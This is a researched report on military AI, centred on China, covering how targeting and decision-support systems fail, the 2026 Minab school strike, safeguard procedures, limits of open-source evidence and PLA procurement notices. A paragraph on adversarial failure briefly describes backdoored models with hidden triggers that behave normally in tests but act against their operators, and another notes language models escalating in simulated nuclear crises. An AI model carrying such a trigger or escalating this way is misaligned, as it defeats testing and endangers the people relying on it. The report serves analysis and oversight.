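# Military AI in China and other states: what is publicly known about safety and oversight

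## Military AI and the steps meant to keep it safe

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as spotting a tank in a drone image or ranking possible targets. China, the United States, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and Britain are among the states that buy, test or use it. They publish much less about how they check that it works than about what they hope to gain from it.

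Machines that can open fire on their own are older than modern AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on US warships, the Patriot air defence missile, and loitering munitions like the Harpy, which circle over an area until they find a target. Newer systems mostly rely on machine learning. Engineers show a program thousands of labelled examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so an armed force can't tell from the code when the program will be wrong and has to learn that from tests and use.

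China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party. The Central Military Commission, a party and state body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands them. The PLA has four services (army, navy, air force and rocket force) and, since a reorganization in 2024, four smaller arms for space, cyber operations, information networks and logistics. Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping stages: mechanization (engines and armour), informatization (sensors and digital networks) and intelligentization (rebuilding the PLA's forces and methods around AI). RAND (2026), which analysed PLA publications and statements up to mid-2025, calls intelligentization a top priority of Xi's and ties it to the goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, cites a 2011 PLA dictionary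 that already defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met this definition, though several of its weapons had comparable functions.

### Three kinds of system

Target recognition software is built into a weapon. An anti-ship missile, for example, can fly to a stretch of sea, compare the radar echoes it receives with stored patterns of ships, and steer for the best match. The crew decides to attack before launch, and the software determines which object the missile hits. Kania traced Chinese work of this sort to a research institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker. In 2015, the institute began working on target recognition with deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind modern image recognition.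 In 2016, it ran a contest in which companies and universities tried to classify radar targets.

A decision support system sorts data, predicts events or proposes targets and plans. A person makes the decisions, and the system does not fire weapons itself. The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

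*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how a session with a more advanced system might run. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move, and asks for a new plan that uses only the forces already in place. The new plan involves a munition with a larger blast. The commander and a military lawyer must now use the software's own estimates to weigh the risk of the target escaping against the greater danger to civilians.

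Autonomous platforms are uncrewed vehicles that find their own way and carry out a task, alone or in a swarm. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the principle of a swarm as many simple members cooperating on a complex task without central control and with limited information about the whole. For example, a dozen small drones might divide a search area among themselves, each adjusting its course to its neighbours. Autonomous platforms need not carry weapons, and an uncrewed vehicle is not autonomous if somebody is steering it by radio. Kania warns that an observer cannot readily tell from appearance alone whether a vehicle is autonomous or remotely steered.

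A single system can move between these categories. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) uses the Patriot as an example. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it without the operator. A weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action is usually called an autonomous weapon. The Patriot is one in auto-fire mode, but outsiders cannot see which mode it is in.

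### How these systems fail

Machine learning programs tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training examples. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston. It would not necessarily work on pictures of Russia or Germany, where the landscape is very different. Weather can have the same effect. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified roughly 60% of objects correctly, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are too old to be used to judge the present version, but they illustrate how an overall accuracy rate can hide much worse performance in some conditions.

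An enemy will also try to make the system fail. Camouflage is the cheapest way, and Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Livingstone's story, said that because of it automatic targeting catches less than half of targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list subtler methods. An adversary can feed the system false sensor signals, corrupt its training data, or plant a hidden trigger, so that the model behaves normally in every test but acts against its operators when the trigger appears. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments with advanced models. This is weaker evidence than a battlefield case, but it is hard to dismiss because a state that suffered such a failure would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

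Poor data can make military AI fail even without an enemy attack. Armed forces have very little data on what matters most to them, as Probasco and colleagues point out, because adversaries hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, and because events such as uprisings number in the hundreds at most. Weather forecasters, by contrast, have instruments that record the same physical process every day. A single sensor that sends too many reports from one area can also skew a military dataset. Simulation helps with missiles and ships, whose physics engineers understand, but much less with people. Even a well-trained program will give a wrong answer if its target file is out of date.

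Systems that work properly on their own can fail when they interact. Members of a swarm react to one another, and opposing systems react to moves that neither side's testers could test in advance. There is less public evidence for this kind of failure than for the others. Kania's concern rests on the general observation that complex systems are more prone to accidents, particularly in contested environments.

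Operators tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that interface design contributes to this bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. Blanchard and Bruun's comparison explains why the bias matters so much for decision support. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person's judgment is therefore a safeguard, which is lost if they trust the system too much.

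### What a failure can lead to

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. CNN reported that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings, some of them in the Pentagon's own targeting platform, that the intelligence was years out of date (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). AI's role in the strike is unsettled. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a likely cause and new technology an unlikely one. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarized a Bloomberg investigation based on officials who knew an unreleased Pentagon review. Bloomberg reported that overreliance on AI contributed, along with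 flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staffing cuts. The two accounts are compatible, because leaving old data in a file is a human error, and software that processes the file faster gives people fewer chances to notice it.

Friendly forces are also at risk. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after their computer misidentified it as an incoming missile and recommended firing, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F-18 during the invasion. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) attributes the two incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several such cases, including the Patriot shootdowns, to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software.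 When the USS John McCain struck an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

A failure could also widen or start a war. In 2023, CSET described two ways this could happen. An insecure or badly trained system may give leaders false information, causing them to respond to a threat that does not exist. Or a state may discover that somebody has compromised its AI when conflict seems close, which gives it a reason to attack immediately because it is unsure whether its forces will keep working. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, showed a marked bias towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises under time pressure. No war is known to have begun this way, so the evidence is limited to reasoning and simulation.

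### Safety, lawfulness and effectiveness

From here on, a system is safe if it does what its users intend and nothing else. It is effective if it helps forces win, and lawful if they can use it within the law of war, which requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions.

A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A missile that reliably hits the hospital its crew aimed at is safe in this narrow sense, but the attack is almost certainly a crime. A drone that a lawyer has rightly cleared may still crash into its own side's trench in fog. Maven's use of 20 people in place of 2,000 is a measure of effectiveness, and doesn't show how many of the resulting targets were wrong. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) makes the same distinction. It disputes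 the claim by Maven's advocates that the system made targeting more accurate and reduced harm, and finds no evidence for it.

Official texts often combine human control, safety and lawfulness. China's 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons, which CISS reproduces, calls a weapon "acceptable" if it stays under human control, if forces can use it safely and reliably, and if it complies with the law of war. The label alone doesn't show which of these conditions anyone checked. NATO's principles for responsible use likewise list lawfulness and reliability under one heading. Translation makes Chinese documents harder to interpret, because *anquan* means both safety and security, and English versions switch between the two.

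Testers can measure reliability more directly than other parts of safety. Blanchard and Bruun define it as working as intended for a given time in a given environment. CISS asks for more, including some resistance to attack and a fallback for severe problems. Under either definition, a claim of reliability means little without a stated environment.

### The chain of safeguards

Procedures differ from state to state. A complete one would have eight steps, each with a product on which later steps depend.

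| Step | What it should produce | What outsiders usually see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | A written statement of the task, the conditions and the errors users can tolerate | At best a procurement notice, the public document that invites bids or announces an award |
| Data | A data set with a record of its origin, age and gaps | Almost nothing |
| Weapons review | A legal opinion on whether forces can use the weapon lawfully, and within what limits | Sometimes the procedure, rarely the opinion |
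| Testing | A report of error rates and the conditions behind them | Summaries in a few countries, elsewhere mostly news of successes |
| Approval | A decision by a named official, with conditions | Sometimes the policy, seldom the decision |
| Supervised use | Orders on place, time and targets, qualified operators, and logs | General principles |
| Investigation after error | A finding of cause and a correction | Sometimes a shortened version, often late |
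| Outside scrutiny | Questions, audits and rulings from people outside the armed forces | Much of it, in countries that have it |

The later steps depend on how precisely the requirement is written. Testers cannot measure a system against a requirement as vague as "recognizes tanks". If the requirement is instead "recognizes these four types of tank, by day and night, and mistakes a civilian lorry for one less than once in a thousand times", engineers know what data to collect, lawyers know what risk to judge and testers know when to fail the system. Testing includes operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the system under conditions close to combat. Lawyers need the test results for the weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires, so the review should not end before testing does. Retraining the software on new data changes its behaviour,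 so the system should then go through several of the steps again.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the early steps matter most, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Blanchard and Bruun describe limits that designers can build in beforehand, such as which types of target a weapon may attack, for how long and within what area. Human supervision can add to these limits. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A human on the loop can watch an attack and stop it, for instance with a kill switch, and a human out of the loop does neither.

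Decision-support software passes through this chain more easily than weapons do. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, does not cover it, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends that commanders specify when, where and for what purpose troops may use the software, that operators on lethal missions pass an examination, that units renew their certification regularly, and that an officer in each unit record errors and harms. CISS cites a Chinese white paper on civilian AI standards that describes a comparable sequence, from design through verification, deployment and monitoring to re-evaluation and withdrawal. It is unclear whether the PLA follows these steps.

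Some of the secrecy is justified, because a test report that lists the conditions in which a missile fails to recognize a ship would also show an enemy how to hide ships. This reason applies less to the investigation of an error that the enemy has already seen. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the US defense secretary when the Pentagon would release its report on Minab, and why the school was still a listed target years after US intelligence had advised taking it off. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths in war, notes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that five months after the strike the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released findings.

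Probasco and colleagues accept that military leaders will be inclined to classify incident reports, but urge them to publish some. Published reports could help other armed forces and civilian users avoid the same mistakes. A state that regularly reported accidents would also find it easier to persuade a rival that a malfunction was not an attack.

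## How outsiders learn about secret military AI

Armed forces rarely publish the reports that would show whether an AI system is safe. Journalists, academics and foreign officials therefore rely mostly on material written for other purposes, such as procurement notices and speeches to diplomats.

### From "wanted" to "used safely"

Suppose a naval unit is interested in software that recognizes ships in drone pictures. An outsider could make six claims about it, and they form a kind of ladder:

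1. Wanted: the unit asked for the software.
2. Bought: a company won the contract.
3. Working: the software recognizes ships in trials.
4. Fielded: ordinary troops have it.
5. Used: they rely on it in real operations.
6. Used safely: in those operations it does what they intend and nothing else.

Evidence that a military ordered an AI system doesn't show that the system was delivered, and evidence of delivery or fielding doesn't show that it works. A unit can cancel a purchase, a company can deliver a system that fails its trials, and an armed force in a hurry can field that system anyway. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China was researching and experimenting with military AI extensively, but that there was little public information about the PLA fielding specific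 systems.

| Source | Who produces it, and for whom | Highest claim it can usually support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for bids | A military unit, for companies | Wanted |
| Award notice | A military unit, for bidders | Bought |
| Journal article | Officers, engineers and academics, for one another | Working, in the developer's own trials |
| Official newspaper | Military journalists, for troops and the public | Fielded, if the article names the unit and the equipment |
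| Parade | The government, for its citizens and other governments | Bought |
| Exercise | Commanders, for training and for show | Fielded |
| Wreckage | Nobody on purpose | Used |
| Leak or insider testimony | A person with access, for a journalist, court or legislature | Used safely |
| Audit or parliamentary paper | Auditors and legislators, for the legislature and the public | Used safely |
| Diplomatic statement | A foreign ministry, for other governments | None (it records a policy) |

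### Procurement notices and journals

PLA units publish procurement notices because they need bids, especially from companies that have never worked for them. They have reason to describe what they want accurately, since a misleading notice would get them the wrong products. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found the requests strikingly explicit, even about sensitive capabilities. Their collection contains no classified requests or major weapons, and many of the requests are for small sums.

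Award notices show who won a contract. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses them to identify the PLA's AI suppliers, but warns that the published awards may not be representative of all its AI purchases. A company that does well on a public contract can later win invitation-only work that the PLA never announces, so public records may stop just as a project becomes serious. A notice that lists no safety requirements is also weak evidence that there were none, because the purchasing unit may have put them in technical documents that only bidders receive.

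Chinese officers, engineers and academics write in military journals for other Chinese specialists, and Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, thinks they are unlikely to deliberately misdescribe a technology to such readers. But openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treated an author's advice that China should develop something as a sign that the PLA still needed it. This inference is reasonable but loose, since an engineer who recommends more work on sensors may also want funding for it.

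Even authors inside the PLA may not know about its newest systems, or may lack permission to discuss them. If an engineer reports that a program recognized 95% of ships, the figure usually comes from a test on the developer's own pictures. It supports the claim that the software worked in that trial, but doesn't show how well it would work for a tired crew in bad weather.

### Newspapers, parades and exercises

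*The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) describes PLA Daily, the PLA's main newspaper, as still one of the best open sources on the PLA's activities, despite its political jargon and lack of specifics. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024) argues that because censors approve what the press publishes, coverage closely reflects the Party's preferences, and a change in coverage can signal a change in policy. An article on human control over weapons is therefore good evidence of what the leadership wants officers to believe, but poor evidence of what a drone crew does.

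The press also leaves things out deliberately. *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, summarizes rules on online military information that took effect on 1 March 2025. The rules encourage people to spread news of achievements in military modernization, but forbid them to spread unpublished information about the development, testing, deployment or performance of weapons. Readers of Chinese websites should therefore expect to see reports of successful trials and almost none of failed ones, however many trials fail.

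Analysts can measure a new drone from parade photographs and count how many pass the stand, although a mock-up would look much the same. Kania warned that a vehicle's appearance doesn't reveal how autonomous it is. Decision support systems are even harder to observe because they are mainly software, which satellites can't photograph.

Exercises are somewhat better evidence because they show ordinary troops with the equipment. The PLA's regional commands post about their drills on the social network Weibo, and Morris finds that Chinese military enthusiasts provide some of the best timely analysis of new capabilities. But commanders can script an exercise, and press officers choose the footage. The enthusiasts are also under pressure. China Brief's *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* reports that the authorities have arrested several people for photographing bases and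 weapons.

### Wreckage, leaks and official papers

Drone wreckage is hard to fake in large quantities, and it proves that the drones were used. Investigators can identify the cameras and processors in it, as they have in Ukraine, but the parts seldom show whether a person approved a drone's last attack. This source hardly exists for China because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Exported Chinese drones do crash in other countries' wars, but they may differ from the ones the PLA keeps.

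Insiders can reveal the facts that are hardest for outsiders to learn. The report that AI contributed to the Minab school strike, for example, came from officials. But insiders choose what to pass on, and they may blame the software to protect the officers who used it, or blame the officers to protect the software. A second source helps, provided that it didn't get its information from the same place, such as a shared memo.

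Leaks are much rarer in China because talking to journalists is risky. Victor cites a survey in which nearly 40% of foreign correspondents in China said that their sources had faced harassment, questioning or detention in 2022, up from 25% the year before. In 2023 a military reporter for the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, disappeared after travelling to Beijing for a security forum. Comparisons between countries can therefore mislead. Outsiders know of more American and Israeli failures partly because Americans and Israelis can usually discuss them without being imprisoned.

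Audits and parliamentary papers also skew comparisons between militaries. An auditor with legal powers can demand test records and interview users to find out whether troops follow the safety rules. The published version usually arrives late and without the classified parts. Because auditors look for faults, a military with strong auditors will have a longer public list of faults than one with none. Some parliamentary papers, like Senator Kaine's letter about Minab, contain only questions, which show what a legislator suspects.

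Diplomats write for other governments. China's 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons is firm evidence of the position China wanted to take at the UN, but its drafters may not have known what the PLA was doing. The Government of Canada's *Reading China from afar* says that Chinese officials, including diplomats, have trouble getting information themselves because the Party ranks above the government. A diplomat could therefore describe in good faith a safeguard that no PLA unit applies.

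### How the evidence gets bent

Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, argues that politically sensitive Chinese material is more likely to disappear than other material. If documents went missing at random, a researcher with half of them could still estimate what the whole collection looks like. When losses are selective, collecting more of what remains doesn't correct the bias. For example, a researcher can't estimate the number of accidents from ten thousand procurement notices that don't mention any.

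Self-censorship produces the same pattern before anybody writes a document, and it may be getting worse. In November 2026, Intelligence Online's *Pékin coupe les fonds à ses chercheurs* reported that the Party had ended funding for research programmes without explanation and was monitoring scholars' exchanges with foreigners. An engineer with doubts about a weapon has little to gain from publishing them under these conditions.

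Translation also adds errors. The Chinese word *zhineng*, usually translated as "intelligent", can describe machine learning or fairly ordinary automation, so a targeting system called "intelligent" in an English summary may only be automated in the ordinary sense. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, by the Berlin research institute MERICS, mentions Covid-19 lab-leak theories that relied on Chinese web pages, which were often mistranslated. Probasco and her co-authors used a language model to translate their notices, but went back to the Chinese text for the ones they analysed.

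Analysts may also assume that a rival thinks as they do, which intelligence officers call mirror-imaging. Morris saw this in war games, where colleagues playing China proposed attacks on Japanese or Philippine civilians early in a conflict, and even nuclear first strikes, although Chinese doctrine and past behaviour pointed to much more calculated escalation. The same habit can mislead analysts about safety in either direction. An American who can't find a Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's test office may conclude that nobody tests, when a research institute or one of the armed services could be doing the work. Another may assume that any serious military must test properly because the Pentagon tries to.

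Western writers also have policies to defend. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, used PLA notices to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. It appeared in April 2026, days before a congressional committee took up bills on the subject. McFaul and Bresnick concede that the notices don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. They also quote Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has a commercial interest in selling chips, as saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American ones. These interests don't make the notices false, but they are a reason to check any claim that the PLA depends on American chips because a unit asked for them.

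Agencies also have budgets at stake. According to Victor, the CIA's director said in 2024 that the agency had more than doubled its spending on China. An armed force asking for money for its own AI also gains when a rival looks advanced. A less obvious bias affects which questions researchers ask. In a separate essay, Messingschlager (2026) argues that Chinese secrecy and Western concern with risk both favour knowledge that fits strategic categories over everyday detail. For military AI, that would mean many studies of China's ambitions and few of how PLA technicians report faults.

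### The narrowing view of China

The analysts Victor interviewed remember the years from about 2000 to the early 2010s as the best time for open research on China. Conditions are still far better than under Mao, but they have since worsened in several ways.

In March 2023 foreign universities learned that from 1 April they would lose access to parts of the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese academic work. Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study. Here's why* reported that the University of California, San Diego, would lose five databases, and that the stated reason was a legally required assessment. According to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), foreign users lost access to theses, census data, statistical yearbooks and conference proceedings. The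 proceedings matter here because engineers often present early results at conferences.

The closure was partial, and some of it was temporary. The California Digital Library, which buys databases for the University of California, announced in *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) that the suspended theses, census data and yearbooks were available again by April 2024. The audit never affected the main journals database, although CNKI removed some articles from it over a separate copyright problem. Access to military research has recovered less. Victor found some journals on national security still closed in 2024, and Morris reports that *China Military Science*, one of the PLA's two most authoritative journals, no longer seems to be available to the public. The PLA has also withdrawn its air force and navy newspapers from outside readers.

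CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* relays a Wall Street Journal report that studies by US think tanks, including CSET, had alarmed Beijing and contributed to the restrictions. If that is right, publishing a striking finding may lead to other researchers losing access to the source behind it.

The procurement notices used in *China's Military AI Wish List* are also no longer online. The paper does not cite individual notices because they are sensitive, though readers are invited to send questions. Other researchers therefore can't easily check the selection or the translations. The PLA clearly cares who circulates such documents. In March 2024, the state-run Global Times (2024) reported that a tendering company had forwarded large numbers of procurement announcements by email and the messaging service WeChat. Investigators treated this as a breach of the rules.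 The company had also kept classified documents on ordinary computers.

The standard textbooks are old. *Science of Campaigns*, which Morris calls the only authoritative text on how the PLA would conduct a campaign, dates from 2006, well before intelligentization. The Central Military Commission issued new guidelines on joint operations in 2020 but has not released the full text. The US government sold English translations of foreign newspapers and military writing to libraries for decades, but the CIA ended that service in 2013.

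However, pages can be missing for technical reasons. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were unreachable from abroad, but only about 10% of the total showed deliberate blocking of foreign visitors. Most of the other failures seemed to come from slow or fragmented networks. MERICS found that only 78% of links to policy documents still worked within two years of publication. Site changes and outages caused most of the failures, with active removal accounting for about 2%. It also found that access to technology policy was shrinking fastest, which is more worrying for research on military AI. Chinese analysts face a similar problem because the United States blocks some government and military sites to users in mainland China and Hong Kong.

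Researchers have adapted by saving copies of what they find and comparing several kinds of source. China Observers' *When the Evidence Base on China Becomes a Policy Risk* recommends stating what each source can and cannot show, and asking why it is still visible. Scholars, journalists and company researchers also met in Berlin in June 2026 to discuss how to study China without endangering themselves or others, according to ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026).

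### What silence is worth

Outsiders find very little information about Chinese safeguards, so their conclusions depend heavily on how they interpret that lack of information. A calculation helps, though its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

Take a secretive military, and start with an even chance that its testing is sound. Suppose it would publish evidence of sound testing 10% of the time if the testing were sound, and 2% of the time if it were not (by exaggerating, say). It publishes nothing. Silence had a 90% chance in the first case and a 98% chance in the second, so by Bayes' rule:

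P(sound | silence) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.48

The estimate has barely moved, from 50% to about 48%. Now take an open military, which would publish 90% of the time if its testing were sound and 10% of the time if not:

P(sound | silence) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.10

In this case, the same silence cuts the estimate from 50% to 10%. The size of the cut depends on how much likelier silence is when the testing is bad. For a military that keeps quiet either way, silence is hardly any likelier, so the estimate barely changes. The 2025 rules on military information are a reason to put China nearer to the first case. The exact rates are debatable, but they make little difference to the result as long as both are low.

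The absence of published Chinese safeguards is only weak evidence that the PLA lacks them. The PLA's secrecy is also no reason to assume that it tests its systems well in private. Greater confidence in either direction requires other evidence, such as Chinese specialists' own complaints about testing.

The even starting point is an assumption. Someone who started at 20%, perhaps because testing military AI is hard for everyone, would end at about 19% for the secretive military.

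Outsiders can learn more from a change in what a military publishes than from steady silence. If the Pentagon stopped releasing a test report that it had issued every year, outsiders would have good reason to ask why. A Chinese report of a successful test would be weaker evidence than it might seem. With the rates above, publication would raise the estimated chance that the testing was sound from 50% to 83%. But if officials published good news almost as readily when the testing was unsound, say 8% of the time instead of 2%, the estimate would rise only to about 56%.

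## What China is buying and building

China publishes little about how it tests military AI, but PLA units have advertised openly for the software. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement notices that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. On their own, such notices support only a claim of "wanted", the lowest rung of the ladder of claims.

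### Choosing and translating the notices

The researchers picked out the AI-related documents from a larger set of PLA procurement documents. They used a list of keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which classified each document using a standard prompt. Their broad definition excluded medical systems but covered anything that might involve developing or using AI, such as specialized chips, autonomous vehicles, and data collection or labelling. The 9,000 notices therefore include virtual reality equipment and factory robots, so the total is not a count of AI weapons.

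The same model translated the notices into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, looking for requests related to command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They mostly left robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later papers. They did not count requests by task, because some notices were vague and others covered several tasks. That was probably wise, but it means the study can't show how many units wanted a certain product or how much they meant to spend. It can show that somebody in the PLA wanted the product, and roughly where requests cluster.

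### What PLA units asked for

The US military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, locating and identifying it, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps. Units wanted software to recognize targets in satellite radar images and video, to spot camouflaged soldiers, and to help missiles tell a target from the clutter around it. A few wanted help assessing damage, for example by measuring how badly a structure was hit from a drone's panoramic pictures.

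Many requests concerned the sea, especially submarines, and Probasco and colleagues see these as an effort to offset an American advantage. Units asked for software to recognize submarines by their sound, to improve the homing of torpedoes, and to build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. A program needs a record of usual sounds to pick out an unusual one, so units also requested data on background ocean noise, on salinity and water temperature, which affect how sound travels, and on the routine movements of merchant ships. Fisheries scientists and weather forecasters use the same data, but the researchers assume a military or security purpose because the buyer is the PLA. That assumption is reasonable, but the buyer's identity doesn't prove the purpose of any single request.

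The requests about space were shorter and harder to interpret. Some units wanted to calculate satellites' orbits, detect when a satellite departs from its normal path, or observe satellites in high orbits from lower ones. The Chinese word *mubiao* can mean a target to attack or an object to detect, so some "target detection" notices may be about ordinary surveillance. In others, the "algorithm" may be standard orbital mechanics with no AI.

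The decision support systems ranged from global forecasting tools to battlefield aids. Units wanted software that would use news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. At least one wanted software to help commanders plan responses to major events at home and abroad. For the battlefield, a unit asked for a system that would automatically match reports about the same target from different sensors. Many armed forces want such tools, but the study suggests that the PLA also wants them because it distrusts its own officers' judgment.

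One notice was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The study's description doesn't specify what "control" means. An operator might give the whole group one task and let software divide it up, or the software might only keep the aircraft on routes that planners had drawn beforehand.

The PLA also wanted AI for work away from the battlefield. One unit requested a deepfake system that would let operators swap faces and generate false scenes, using a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for Tibet. One request for base security listed over 1,000 cameras and more than 250 drones.

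### Small budgets and short deadlines

Most of the notices involved fairly small budgets, and many gave the winning bidder only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of prototyping. A unit can buy a rough version cheaply, test whether it is useful, and then drop it or order a better one. The small budgets may also mean that buyers expect many projects to fail.

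Data on contract awards fit this reading. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a contract value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. That average could pay a small team to build a demonstration, but not to develop a major weapon.

Some of the short deadlines, though, are for products that already exist, such as cameras, servers and standard software, which a supplier can deliver in a few months. The PLA is also more cautious than the deadlines suggest, since many notices require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies.

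Six months is enough to build a program that recognizes ships in a demonstration, but hardly enough to collect pictures from every season and try the program with ordinary crews in bad weather. This is dangerous only if a unit puts the prototype into service as it is instead of treating it as an experiment. The study can't show whether this happens, because it has no information on how the products performed or whether the PLA adopted them.

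### Requirements for safety and testing

The study reports no safety or testing requirements for any targeting or decision support system. It mentions a few performance requirements for other systems. A unit that wanted to link weapons and reconnaissance through a "tactical cloud" asked for communications with "high reliability". Buyers of surveillance cameras were far more specific. Some wanted an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and the ability to identify a person from a photograph taken 60 degrees to the side with up to 97% accuracy. A request for a deepfake detector included three benchmark datasets, which would let the buyer measure the detector's error rate.

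So PLA buyers know how to write a measurable requirement, and they may write them for targeting software too. Probasco and colleagues set out to describe what the PLA wants, and they don't report having searched for safety clauses. Requirements could also be in documents that only bidders receive.

The award data contain some better evidence of testing work. According to McFaul and colleagues, Beijing Jiao Tong University won a contract to develop an "uncertainty analysis module" and a verification environment for deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Uncertainty analysis estimates how far to trust a program's answer, so the program can flag situations unlike those in its training. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates false targets for drones, which engineers could use to see what fools a drone's recognition system. A subsidiary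 of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation was to develop measures to verify how well the sensors on its Rainbow-4 drone perform.

These contracts show that some PLA units have paid for tools to check AI, but not that anyone has used them or that a bad result would stop a system from entering service.

### The civilian suppliers

China's state-owned arms makers have historically struggled to develop the software that intelligentization needs, so the PLA has turned to civilian companies and universities. In the award data, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won two or more. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report state ownership. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. The 243 vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research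 institutions.

Nontraditional vendors, which are civilian companies, received less than half of the money. They won $100.8 million in contracts of known value, compared with $242.9 million for state-owned enterprises. The state-owned enterprises are the older arms makers and still get the large projects, while the nontraditional vendors supply many small pieces. The average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned enterprise and $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor.

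The line between the two groups is also blurry, because it depends on what companies report on their own websites. The nontraditional vendor with the most contracts was iFlytek Digital, which won 20, including one for speech processing and translation and another for an "auxiliary decision-support system". It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, which helped build state surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet, until iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021. iFlytek executives were among the ultimate owners after the sale. The researchers say that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

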